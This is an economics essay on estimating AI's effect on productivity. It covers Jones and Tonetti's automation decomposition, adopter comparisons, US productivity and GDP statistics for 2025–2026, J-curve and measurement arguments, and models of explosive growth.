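2. They allow for the fact that people can concentrate on fewer tasks as machines take over the rest, which raises this figure even if nobody gets better at anything. Machines took over an estimated 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, this is worth 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points.
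3. Subtracting 2.4 from 2.3 leaves −0.1.

The result is an upper bound because it rests on the assumption that newly automated tasks had been using at least as much labour as the average remaining task. The justification given is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complicated arithmetic, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

The −0.1 per cent is another remainder, so it does not prove that better machines produced a huge offsetting gain and kept American productivity from stagnating for seventy years. Depletion, harder research or a less efficient allocation of resources could have pulled it down. Jones and Tonetti can't separate these influences, and the figure does not measure how much conditions worsened. It also covers every machine since 1950, from combine harvesters to spreadsheets, so it gives no separate estimate for AI.

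### Freezing automation in 1950

To estimate what automation contributed, Jones and Tonetti imagine that machines took over no new tasks after 1950. In this scenario, machines keep improving at the tasks they already perform, and human and other productivity grow as they did in reality.

At first, better machines still raise output. But the automated tasks become so cheap that they make up a shrinking share of total spending, so further improvement adds less to output. In the calculation, capital's share of income falls almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42 per cent. TFP growth is 1.0 percentage point a year lower, a fall of 87 per cent. TFP actually grew about 2.4-fold over the 73 years, but with automation frozen it would have grown by only about 12 per cent.

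If automation had been frozen at its 1950 level, farming would have lost 28 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity since then. If it had been frozen at its 1987 level, computer manufacturing would have lost 20 per cent of its growth since that year, and retail, software publishing and car manufacturing would each have lost at least half.

Jones and Tonetti also show that automation's contribution could be counted as zero. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They compare this with asking how much growth is due to new companies. Google contributed little in its first year, so the answer depends on how many later years one counts. The freeze test includes all the improvement that followed automation, so it is closer to what most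 people mean when they ask how much automation contributed.

The headline figure is sensitive to the assumptions, as their results for private business show:

| Elasticity between tasks | Pace of automation | People's plus other growth, at most | Machines' lead over people, at least | Growth lost in the freeze, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | As estimated | 0.4 | 2.2 | 57% |
| 0.3 | As estimated | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
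| 0.5 | As estimated | −0.9 | 6.2 | 134% |
| 0.3 | Half as fast | 1.1 | 0.1 | not reported |

A loss of 134 per cent means that TFP would have fallen. The last row is more troubling because if automation had proceeded at half the estimated pace, machines' measured lead would nearly disappear, and almost all TFP growth might have come from people and other sources.

To estimate the pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it what fraction of each task machines performed in various years. The answers imply that machines performed 33 per cent of private business tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023.

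Jones and Tonetti considered employing research assistants to date the tasks but expected it to be hard to keep their judgements consistent. A chatbot's consistency is useful, but its dates can still be wrong. Each task counts equally, so the totals could change if the chatbot split management into ten tasks instead of treating it as one. Requiring every task to have existed in 1950 could also leave out new kinds of human work and make automation look more complete than it is. The economists plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary. That would reveal random errors, but not a mistake the chatbot makes every time, so historians or engineers should also date a sample of the tasks independently.

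Even with perfect dates, the freeze would not describe an economy without automation, because research would have shifted if firms could not automate more tasks, as Jones and Tonetti acknowledge. Coey (2026) makes a related criticism of their forecasts in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, arguing that strong incentives direct innovation towards bottlenecks and that people and machines often do a task together instead of one replacing the other. If so, engineers who could not automate typing after 1950 would have put more effort into helping typists, and the true loss would be smaller than estimated. Although the 87 per cent is a lower bound within the model, it may therefore overstate what automation contributed.

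The paper's numbers have changed between versions. The February 2026 abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) gave machines a lead of at least 5 points a year, using a slightly different definition. The 29 March version gives at least 3 across the sectors studied. A February summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The March version carries a warning that its numbers may change, and they may have changed since, because a July blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), quotes growth of 13 per cent by 2040 from the paper's fastest simulation of the future, compared with just under 10 per cent in the March version.

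### Comparing early and late adopters

Organisations rarely give everyone AI at once, so those still without it can show what would have happened otherwise. For example, the customer service firm that recorded the 14 per cent gain introduced its AI assistant gradually. Aghion and Bunel report that the gain settled at about 25 per cent after three months. If customers' questions had become harder during that time, staff without the assistant would have faced them too.

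The same method can reveal an offsetting gain that a before-and-after study would miss. Suppose some mines install an AI system now and others three years later, while ore grades fall everywhere.

| Cost per tonne of metal | Before | Three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines that install AI now | 100 | 101 | +1% |
| Mines still waiting | 100 | 109 | +9% |

Comparing the early adopters with the other mines suggests that AI reduced costs by about 7 per cent, whereas a before-and-after study of the early adopters alone would suggest that it raised them slightly. If the 7 per cent estimate is right, costs at the late adopters should also start to fall below the old trend once they install the system.

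The comparison can mislead if managers choose which mines adopt first for reasons related to costs. They may start with the best-run mines, or with those whose ore is deteriorating fastest. Researchers can check whether costs in the two groups moved together in earlier years. A natural experiment is better still, because something outside the managers' control determines who gets the technology. For example, regional subsidies led some Japanese nursing homes to buy robots.

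Gains that grow over time cause a subtler problem. Suppose AI cuts a mine's costs by 3 per cent in its first year and another 3 per cent in its second. If late adopters install it a year after early adopters, both groups' costs fall 3 per cent that year. An analyst who used the early adopters as the comparison group would find no effect. The analyst should compare the late adopters only with mines that still have no AI.

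The mines still waiting for AI may also differ from mines in an economy where AI never existed. A company that expects to install AI in two years may put off buying other equipment, so its costs rise more than they otherwise would and the comparison overstates AI's benefit. If the early adopters produce enough extra copper to lower its price, the others may close their most expensive pits. This lowers their average costs and makes the comparison understate the benefit.

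Despite these problems, such comparisons are the best check on the larger estimates. In the example of the sector that still costs 100, costs without AI would have reached 134 only if AI was responsible for the whole offset. Suppose comparisons of adopters showed that AI cut the sector's costs by only 1.5 per cent a year. Costs without AI would then have been 116 after ten years, and something else must have offset the rest of the worsening. The upper bound on AI's saving would fall from 34 to 16, or from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent of output.

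Researchers also have to allow for incomplete adoption. If AI cuts costs by 7 per cent at mines that produce 40 per cent of a sector's output, it cuts the sector's costs by about 2.8 per cent. If the sector accounts for 5 per cent of the economy, the economy-wide gain under Hulten's formula is 0.14 per cent.

These comparisons are possible only while some mines still operate without the system. Once every mine has it, costs without it can no longer be observed. Before adoption is complete, companies and statistical offices would have to record who adopted AI, when, and under what conditions.

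## What US statistics for 2025 and 2026 can and cannot show

US productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but AI has probably contributed little to the increase so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI had only small effects on national productivity up to mid-2026. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They expect large and lasting gains from AI eventually, but most firms still use it lightly or not at all.

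The official figures fit this judgement fairly well. But they can't distinguish a small effect from a larger one that worsening conditions have cancelled.

### The timing of the pickup

The figures below cover businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of US GDP. They come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and, for the latest year, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

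| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year |
|---|---|
| Start of 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

The recent rate is a return to the long-run average after a slow decade. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, almost halfway through the period that began at the end of 2019, so AI can't explain the early part of the pickup.

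Productivity growth is too erratic for a single quarter to show much. At annual rates, productivity grew 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth of 3.6 per cent in that quarter, but this is a first estimate. In August, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its first-quarter figure from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, a revision about as large as any effect AI is likely to have had.

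Some revisions to productivity come from changes in the count of hours worked. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its figures for hours worked in every quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised recorded productivity. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had previously seen no trace of AI in the national figures, but that month took a large upward revision as a sign of AI gains. AI may have helped firms manage with fewer hours, but the new figures did not show that firms produced more.

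### Slower growth in hours

In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes the pickup in productivity growth to the labour market. He reports that output per hour grew 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4 per cent a year since 2022. Output grew at about the same pace in both periods, but annual growth in labour input was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the second. During the internet boom, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 per cent a year to about 5 per cent between 1995 and 2000.

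The bureau's figures show that hours were still rising in the year to mid-2026, but only by 0.2 per cent, although Luck sometimes describes them as falling. His argument depends only on the slowdown in their growth.

Firms might have produced the same output with fewer hours because they cut workers they didn't need, or because they were short of workers and found ways to manage with fewer. If technology made up for a shortage, the gain would be an offsetting one, like those machines can provide in an ageing country, and it would show up in output per hour.

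Luck prefers the first account. He argues that many firms kept surplus staff through 2020 and 2021 while they waited for demand to recover. He finds that growth in hours worked later slowed most in the industries with the most surplus labour. He also tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. None predicted which industries economised on labour after 2022, or where productivity accelerated up to 2024.

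This is good evidence against a large AI effect before 2025, and it also counts against the idea that AI was replacing scarce workers. It explains the pickup less well. An extra 1.1 points a year for about four years adds up to more than 4 per cent, so firms would have needed that share of their hours to be surplus at the start, when many were complaining that they couldn't find staff. The industry data also end in 2024, so they don't cover the much more capable AI systems released since.

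Luck also cites the San Francisco Fed's estimate of total factor productivity (TFP), which removes the effect of working people and machines harder. It grew only 0.07 per cent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 per cent. One year's estimate is rough. Even if it is right, near-zero growth could mean either that technology did not improve or that worsening conditions offset its gains.

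### The information sector

The most encouraging figures for AI are in St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026).

| Growth in output per worker | Information sector | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 2010–2026, % a year | 7.68 | 1.22 |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026, % | 13.70 | 2.17 |

The sector covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, and employs 1.8 per cent of American workers. If it produces about 5 per cent of GDP, its extra 6 percentage points of growth would add about 0.3 points to national growth in output per worker, almost a third of the amount by which national growth exceeded its average.

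But the information sector sells AI as well as using it. A company that fills a new data centre with servers and rents them out can multiply its output while hiring few people. Each worker then has far more equipment, as in the example of Bob and his excavator, and TFP need not change. The figures also count workers rather than hours, and a single year of fast growth could be a coincidence.

Gains from using AI should also appear in other industries that rely on it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. The highly exposed group consists of information, finance, and professional and business services. Its output per hour has tended to grow faster than the other groups', but all three trends have been fairly steady over time. A widening gap in growth rates would be better evidence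 of gains from AI, although it could also have other causes.

### How data centres add to GDP

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because GDP counts the construction of data centres as investment. The investment figure includes foreign chips and servers, so statisticians subtract imports to leave only what the country produced. The subtraction doesn't mean that imports reduce domestic production.

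Suppose companies raise their yearly spending on US data centres from $400 billion to $600 billion and keep it there. Half of the money goes on imports, and GDP is $30 trillion.

| Change from the year before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, $ billion | +200 | 0 |
| Imports, $ billion | +100 | 0 |
| GDP, $ billion | +100 | 0 |
| Contribution to GDP growth, points | 0.33 | 0 |

Spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If a country spends a large but constant amount on data centres each year, building them adds nothing further to growth, and any later contribution from them has to come from what the computers do.

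Half is a realistic estimate of the import share of data-centre investment. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), attributes this estimate to Carollo and colleagues. They also calculate from announced projects that data-centre investment will exceed $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, or more than 2 per cent of GDP. The domestic part would then be a little over 1 per cent of GDP.

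Other totals for the same boom differ widely because they measure different things. Companies announced plans worth more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, but they will spread that spending over several years and may cancel some of it. Morgan Stanley expects the large cloud companies to invest $946 billion in 2026 and $1.66 trillion in 2027. These company totals can include sites abroad and, as Soto and colleagues point out, equipment unrelated to AI. They also increasingly leave out data centres that the companies lease from others.

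Estimates of the effect on GDP growth vary for similar reasons. The national accounts have no line for AI, so researchers have to decide which kinds of software, computers and power equipment to include, and how much of each was imported. Some extend the trend from before 2023 and count any spending above it as AI. This method becomes less reliable every year because nobody knows how many computers firms would have bought by now without AI. Soto and colleagues find that their chosen categories contributed meaningfully to growth from early 2025 to early 2026. But after they subtract imports, the contribution varies widely from quarter to quarter, because a surge in computer imports can offset much of the investment.

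Data centres may also displace other projects. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that surging investment in data centres is pushing interest rates up, but that lower housing investment is offsetting this for now. If some of the electricians working on data centres would otherwise have wired houses, the net addition to GDP is smaller than the spending on data centres.

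None of this spending is evidence of an offsetting gain. A forecaster who sees GDP rise during the construction boom could easily overestimate AI's effect on productivity and then mistake the end of the boom for a failure of the technology.

### What rival explanations predict

Economists have several explanations for why AI's measured gains are small, and more than one may be true. For each explanation, the table shows what we would expect to see if it were true.

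| Explanation | Unit costs | Input use | Prices | Differences between industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has done little so far | Same as at similar firms without AI | Unchanged | Unchanged | AI use doesn't predict productivity |
| Gains come late | Higher at first, lower later | More staff time spent on training and redesign | No fall until the redesign is complete | Heavy users do worse at first and better later |
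| Benefits escape GDP | Little change | Little change at firms | Free or very cheap services for households | Largest where AI replaces services that households used to buy |
| Gains offset worsening conditions | Flat, but lower than at similar firms without AI | Flat per unit of output | Flat | AI use doesn't predict productivity if conditions worsened most where firms use AI most |

Distinguishing a small AI effect from a larger one that offset worsening conditions requires either data on firms without AI for comparison or a separate measure of conditions, and the quarterly productivity statistics contain neither.

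### The case for a small effect

The simplest explanation is that few people use AI enough to affect national figures. According to 金融界, more than 40 per cent of American workers use it at work, but only about 10 per cent use it daily. The Census Bureau estimates that about 20 per cent of firms use it, while estimates from other surveys range from 58 to 78 per cent, depending on the wording of the questions and the firms covered. Firms tend to use it in a few departments, such as marketing or IT, and less often in research.

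AI may have added too little to output per hour to show up in the US figures. As a rough calculation, suppose the tenth of workers who use AI daily get 14 per cent more done, as in the study of customer service staff, but only in a quarter of their work. Total output per hour would rise by about 0.35 per cent. Over three and a half years, that is 0.1 percentage points a year, far too little to see in figures that statisticians revise by half a point. Newer systems probably save more time than the one in that study, and occasional users also gain something, so the effect could be several times as large and still be hard to see.

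Unit costs are hard to interpret because a firm could save labour with AI and keep the saving as profit, or spend it on equipment, without cutting its prices. In the year to mid-2026, labour costs per unit of output rose 1.4 per cent across US business, while the price of that output rose 4.7 per cent. The difference went to profits, depreciation, interest and taxes, which together rose 8.6 per cent per unit. Labour's share of output outside farming fell to 52.9 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

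Over longer periods, competition should push companies to pass some of the savings on to buyers. The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) finds that producer prices have risen more slowly in industries with unusually strong productivity growth than in other industries. The Minneapolis Fed reports that AI has not yet had an evident effect of this kind on inflation.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of executives, finds that firms benefit from AI mainly through innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting, and that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive. This suggests another reason why costs may be a poor guide. If AI helps a software company design a better product, the company's costs may stay the same, and statisticians will record a gain only if they notice the improvement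 in quality.

AI also seems to be replacing some labour. Carollo and colleagues cite a finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI fell 16 per cent relative to older colleagues and to less exposed occupations, mostly because firms hired fewer beginners rather than because they laid people off. These occupations are a small part of total employment, so the finding implies that the national effect may be small but is not zero.

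### Late gains and the J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the productivity J-curve, in which recorded productivity dips and later recovers when statisticians don't count a firm's reorganisation as investment.

Suppose a firm always employs 100 people, each of whom normally produces one unit a year. While the firm adopts AI, ten of them stop producing units and redesign its operations. They then return to production, and everyone produces 15 per cent more than before.

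| | Before | During redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Redesign work, valued at its cost in units | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recorded change in productivity | | −10% | +28% |
| Change if statisticians counted the redesign | | 0% | +15% |

The statistics understate productivity growth during the redesign and overstate it afterwards. If the firm kept ten people on redesign permanently, recorded productivity would stay too low, but its growth rate would soon be about right. The J-curve therefore lowers recorded growth only while unrecorded investment is rising as a share of output.

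Unrecorded investment can hide only a limited amount of productivity growth. US businesses outside farming produce roughly $23 trillion a year if GDP is $30 trillion. Their unrecorded investment would have to rise by about $230 billion in a year to hide one percentage point of productivity growth, and by a similar amount the next year to hide another. With one worker in ten using AI daily, a few tenths of a point seems more plausible.

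Luck reports that capital input has been growing more slowly than before 2020, which is odd for an economy investing heavily in labour-saving technology, "unless intangible capital is being dramatically mismeasured". Advocates of the J-curve would answer that their theory predicts this unmeasured capital. Surveys of how many hours staff spend on training and redesign could help settle the matter. The shallow use of AI suggests that many firms have hardly begun to reorganise, so their gains may come late simply because they invest late.

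The J-curve fits the information sector poorly. A heavy user of AI that is in the middle of reorganising should show weak recorded productivity, but the sector's grew by 13.7 per cent.

### Free benefits and contests

Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, argues in Gulf Times that AI may never add much to measured growth, however useful it becomes. One reason is that its benefits may be almost free. When a drug's patent expires, its price falls towards the cost of making it, and the drug adds very little to GDP even if it cures as many people as before. Turner imagines a cheap drug in 2070 that gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health, and expects it to add almost nothing to world GDP.

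The argument is right about the drug's value to patients but overstated for GDP as a whole. Real GDP measures quantities, so a fall in price doesn't by itself reduce it. If healthy people need fewer nurses and hospitals, the nurses and hospital builders can produce something else, which GDP will include. The benefits of free AI used by a business can also show up in that business's output. GDP is most likely to leave out benefits that households enjoy directly, such as a chatbot's explanation of a tax form.

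About half of American adults use AI outside work, mainly to look things up and to write. If 130 million people each got $20 a month more in value from it than they paid, the uncounted benefit would be about $31 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of GDP. At $100 a month, it would be about 0.5 per cent. These values are hypothetical, but they suggest that free services could matter for living standards without accounting for a large shortfall in productivity growth.

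Turner's other reason is that much economic activity is a contest. If one law firm uses AI to search every precedent, its opponent will do the same, and neither gains a lasting advantage. Companies that use AI to write advertisements mostly take customers from one another. If he is right, lawyers will spend no fewer hours per case even though AI makes each search much faster. Turner notes that employment and pay in commercial law are still growing, which is consistent with his argument, but an increase in demand for lawyers could also explain it.

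As with banks and fraudsters who both adopt AI, each law firm gains from its own system, but the country may gain nothing.

Turner also claims that no earlier wave of computing measurably affected medium-term growth. That is hard to reconcile with the acceleration in US output and productivity in the late 1990s, which most economists attribute largely to information technology.

### What the offset explanation needs

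Even if worsening conditions affect every industry equally, they can hide AI's contribution in national figures, but they can't hide it as easily when industries are compared. In the example below, AI adds 2 points a year to productivity growth in one industry and nothing in another, while other improvements add 1 point in both.

| Recorded growth, points a year | Industry that uses AI heavily | Industry without AI |
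|---|---|---|
| Worsening conditions cost each industry 1 point | 2 | 0 |
| They cost the AI user 3 points and the other industry 1 point | 0 | 0 |

The gain from AI disappears from the comparison only in the bottom row. Luck found no sign of large gains from AI up to 2024. Worsening conditions could have hidden such gains only if conditions worsened more in the industries most exposed to AI, and by about as much as AI helped. General ageing or a national shortage of workers would not be enough to hide them.

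That would be a strange coincidence unless the two are linked. Firms might adopt AI fastest where their work is getting harder, much as an ageing workforce led manufacturers to buy robots. AI might also make the work harder, by creating large amounts of convincing fraud for a bank to catch or clutter for a software company to sort through.

To support the explanation, researchers need evidence of how difficult the work has become. For a software company, that could be the hours needed without AI to make the same kind of change to its code in 2021 and in 2026. For a bank, it could be the number of attempted frauds per million payments, and for an insurer, the number of checks that regulators require on each policy. As in mining, the measure must be independent of the productivity figures. Soto and colleagues list public indicators of AI capabilities, investment, adoption and effects on jobs,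 but none that measure the difficulty of the work.

Comparing the same industry in different states could also help. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a paper on the website of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, links surveys of AI use to employment, earnings and output by state and industry. Its statistical method removes the effects of anything that changes an industry equally across the country in a given year. A new rule that burdened every American bank would therefore not hide the benefits of AI in the states where banks use it most. However, the surveys of AI use date from 2025 and 2026, while the economic data run from 2016 to 2024, so any link may arise because businesses that were already growing were readier to adopt AI.

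AI may be offsetting worsening conditions in the US, but the evidence so far is much weaker than in Australian mining, where researchers could measure ore quality. A small effect from shallow use of AI explains the same US figures with fewer assumptions.

### Netting off the cost of the AI boom

AI is also making some things more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find that the boom has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other data-centre components, and that these increases, together with higher software prices, have raised headline inflation. Software companies may be charging customers for new AI features. *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that consumers are paying more for laptops and electricity.

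Consumer prices in the category covering video, audio, photographic and computing equipment and software rose almost 8 per cent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 per cent a year in the previous three years. 金融界 also reports that since January 2025, inflation in the categories most exposed to data centres has been about 5 percentage points higher than in a typical category. AI may not explain all of the difference, because tariffs also raised the price of imported electronics.

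These increases are a cost of AI that analysts should deduct from its savings. In the hypothetical firm below, AI cuts labour costs by 3 per cent. The firm pays 10 per cent more for electricity than it would have without the boom, and 11 per cent more for computers and software, because their prices rose by 8 per cent instead of falling by 3 per cent.

| Item | Share of the firm's costs | Effect on total cost, % |
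|---|---|---|
| Labour saved by AI | 60% | −1.80 |
| Subscriptions to AI services | New expense | +0.50 |
| Dearer computers and software | 5% | +0.55 |
| Dearer electricity | 3% | +0.30 |
| Net effect | | −0.45 |

A similar firm without AI also pays more for computers and power, so its costs rise by 0.85 per cent. Comparing the two firms suggests that AI saves 1.3 per cent, almost three times the true net saving of 0.45 per cent, because the comparison cancels out everything that affects both firms, including the price rises that AI caused. TFP also excludes these price rises, because it compares quantities of inputs, not their prices.

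Some of the extra cost is a transfer within the United States. When an American power company charges more for electricity from an old plant, the extra money goes from its customers to its owners. The extra money paid for imported memory is a loss to the country, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 per cent of the world's supply of the main type. New factories and power stations should eventually bring prices down, but perhaps not soon, because the wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

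## What worsening conditions do to explosive-growth forecasts

Explosive growth is growth in national or world output of about 30 per cent a year or more, which doubles output in less than three years. In an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, worsening conditions that subtract two percentage points from growth can hide a large contribution from AI. At 30 per cent a year, the same two points would hardly matter. Worsening conditions could therefore prevent explosive growth only if they became more severe as the economy sped up.

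### Why some models predict explosive growth

Companies can build as many machines as they can afford, but they can't do the same with workers. If a factory doubles its machines and keeps the same staff, its output less than doubles, and each further machine adds less than the one before. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider an economy in which AI can do most or all human work. Companies could then increase labour too, by buying chips and running more copies of the same AI, and could spend part of the proceeds on more chips.

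Their simplest calculation has no technical progress at all. Output grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

*cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)*

One estimate puts the cost of enough computing to match a human brain at about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices. An economy would then have to invest a fifth of its output, as many countries already do. But if the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, as some estimates suggest, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Including the cost of robots, which the calculation leaves out, would raise the required investment further, though falling chip prices would reduce it.

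AI could also improve itself and other technologies through research. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more AI researchers, and they improve technology further. This loop speeds up growth only if it more than offsets the rising difficulty of research.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, built both mechanisms into a simulation called *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), although the simulation's research loop covers only chips and AI software. An imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, chips, research and other machinery. More computing lets AI take on more tasks and do more work on each. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires AI to automate roughly 50 to 70 per cent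 of tasks.

A rough calculation shows how partial automation can have such a large effect. GATE's default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. If AI supplied unlimited labour for 30 per cent of tasks and people moved to the other 70 per cent, the economy's effective labour would rise about 2.5-fold. If labour accounts for 60 per cent of production, output would rise by about 70 per cent even without new machines. That is growth of about 20 per cent a year if the change takes three years, but less than 2 per cent a year if it takes thirty.

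Growth is fast in GATE because the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 per cent of world output and far more than companies actually invest. The default simulation gives growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They therefore added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how much work AI can automate, and displaced workers can't switch tasks. With these obstacles, growth is 12 per cent when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

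Even Erdil does not personally expect US growth to average 30 per cent a year over the next ten years, although the model gives that result with some reasonable settings (quoted in Tom Cunningham, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, 2025).

### A constant drag

Suppose AI's contribution to annual growth doubles every *T* years, and worsening conditions take away *d* points a year. To bring growth up to a threshold *θ*, AI has to add *θ + d* points instead of *θ*, which takes longer by

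*delay = T × log₂((θ + d) ÷ θ)*

In the table, AI adds 0.5 points in year 0, its contribution doubles every three years, and the drag is 2 points.

| Growth threshold | Year reached without the drag | Year reached with it | Delay, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.8 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 13.0 | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 17.7 | 18.0 | 0.3 |

The formula leaves out growth from other sources, and including it lengthens the delay at low thresholds. If other improvements add 2 points a year, AI needs to add only 1 point to bring growth to 3 per cent, but 3 points if there is also a drag, so the delay is 4.8 years. At the 30 per cent threshold, the delay remains 0.3 years.

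These delays come from comparing an economy that has the drag with one that doesn't, so they are not corrections to apply to a forecast. A forecast that starts from today's 2 per cent growth already includes today's drag, because ageing and harder research are part of why growth is only 2 per cent. The forecast would be too high only if the drag increased.

Ageing comes closest to a constant drag, since people retire at much the same pace whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. The estimate by Maestas and colleagues implies that ageing lowers annual growth in the United States by 0.6 percentage points in the 2020s. In the mildest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds less than half a point to annual growth by 2030, so ageing could offset all of it. In their most extreme scenario, GDP grows 15 per cent a year, and few people would notice the effect of ageing. AI that replaced most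 human labour would also make the size of the workforce less important for output.

The delays are short only because AI's contribution keeps doubling. If it levelled off at 4 points, a 2-point drag would keep growth below 3 per cent permanently, unless something else raised growth.

### A drag that grows with the economy

A faster-growing economy depletes resources faster. If output doubles every three years and copper use keeps pace, each three-year period uses about as much copper as all earlier periods together. If extraction costs rise by a fixed percentage each time total past extraction doubles, they will rise ten times as fast at 30 per cent growth as at 3 per cent, and the drag on economic growth will be a fixed fraction of the growth rate. The drag could also rise more than proportionally, for example because new mines and power lines take years to build.

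| Size of the drag | Delay at 3% growth, years | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 points | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Half the growth rate | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Proportional to the square of the growth rate, and 0.5 points at 3% | 0.7 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

In the bottom row, the drag is 50 percentage points when growth reaches 30 per cent, yet it delays explosive growth by only about four years. AI's contribution in this example doubles every three years regardless of the rest of the economy, so it soon exceeds even a huge drag. A drag can prevent explosive growth only if it also slows the doubling.

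Depletion alone would slow growth only slightly at first. If mining and energy make up 5 per cent of the economy's costs, and their unit costs rise 0.5 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in total past extraction, depletion would reduce 30 per cent growth by about 0.75 percentage points. The effect would become serious if scarce materials took a growing share of spending.

### When research feedback outruns rising difficulty

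Harder research directly affects the doubling. In the standard research equation, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β how quickly research gets harder. To complete the loop, let output depend on *A*, the level of technology, and on *M*, the stock of machines and AI workers:

*output = A × M^m*

Now suppose that output rises by 1 per cent and the economy invests the same share of it as before. In time, the stock of machines and AI workers also rises by 1 per cent, which adds *m* per cent to output. Research spending rises by 1 per cent as well, and technology can advance by an extra λ ÷ β per cent before the added difficulty cancels the effect of the added spending. The first 1 per cent has then produced a second gain of *m* + λ ÷ β per cent. Growth accelerates if the second gain is larger than the first, so the condition is

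*m + λ ÷ β > 1*

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition more formally. For the whole US economy they take λ ÷ β to be about 0.32, the estimate behind the finding that research effort has to grow about three times as fast as technology. The loop therefore accelerates if *m* is above 0.68. In today's economy, capital earns about 40 per cent of income, so *m* is about 0.4 and the loop dies away unless something else keeps growing, such as the population. If AI could do all human work, doubling the machines and AI workers should nearly double output, so *m* would be close to 1. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think it very unlikely (a probability of 1 to 10 per cent) that the growing difficulty of research would by itself prevent explosive growth.

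The condition is much less reassuring when AI replaces people gradually. Jones and Tonetti calculate a similar number, Φ, for their model of the US economy, in which new ideas improve machines and better machines take over more tasks. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at

*long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)*

They obtain Φ = 0.95 if machines everywhere keep improving at the pace of US private business since 1950, and 2.06 if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The table also shows what their formulas give when only one assumption changes. The years to explosion come from a simplified equation that ignores weak links. In the full simulation, the explosion takes about 40 years instead of 23.

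| Assumption | Long-run growth at the private business pace | Years to explosion at the computer industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 19% | 23 |
| Research effort has to grow four times as fast as technology, not three | 2.5% | 44 |
| Population grows 0.33% a year, not 1% | 6% | 23 |

At the private business pace, a moderate increase in the difficulty of research lowers eventual growth from 19 per cent to close to today's rate. The long-run figure is very sensitive because Φ is so near 1, so it is not very reliable. The economy would also take more than a century to approach it. At the computer industry pace, harder research postpones the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

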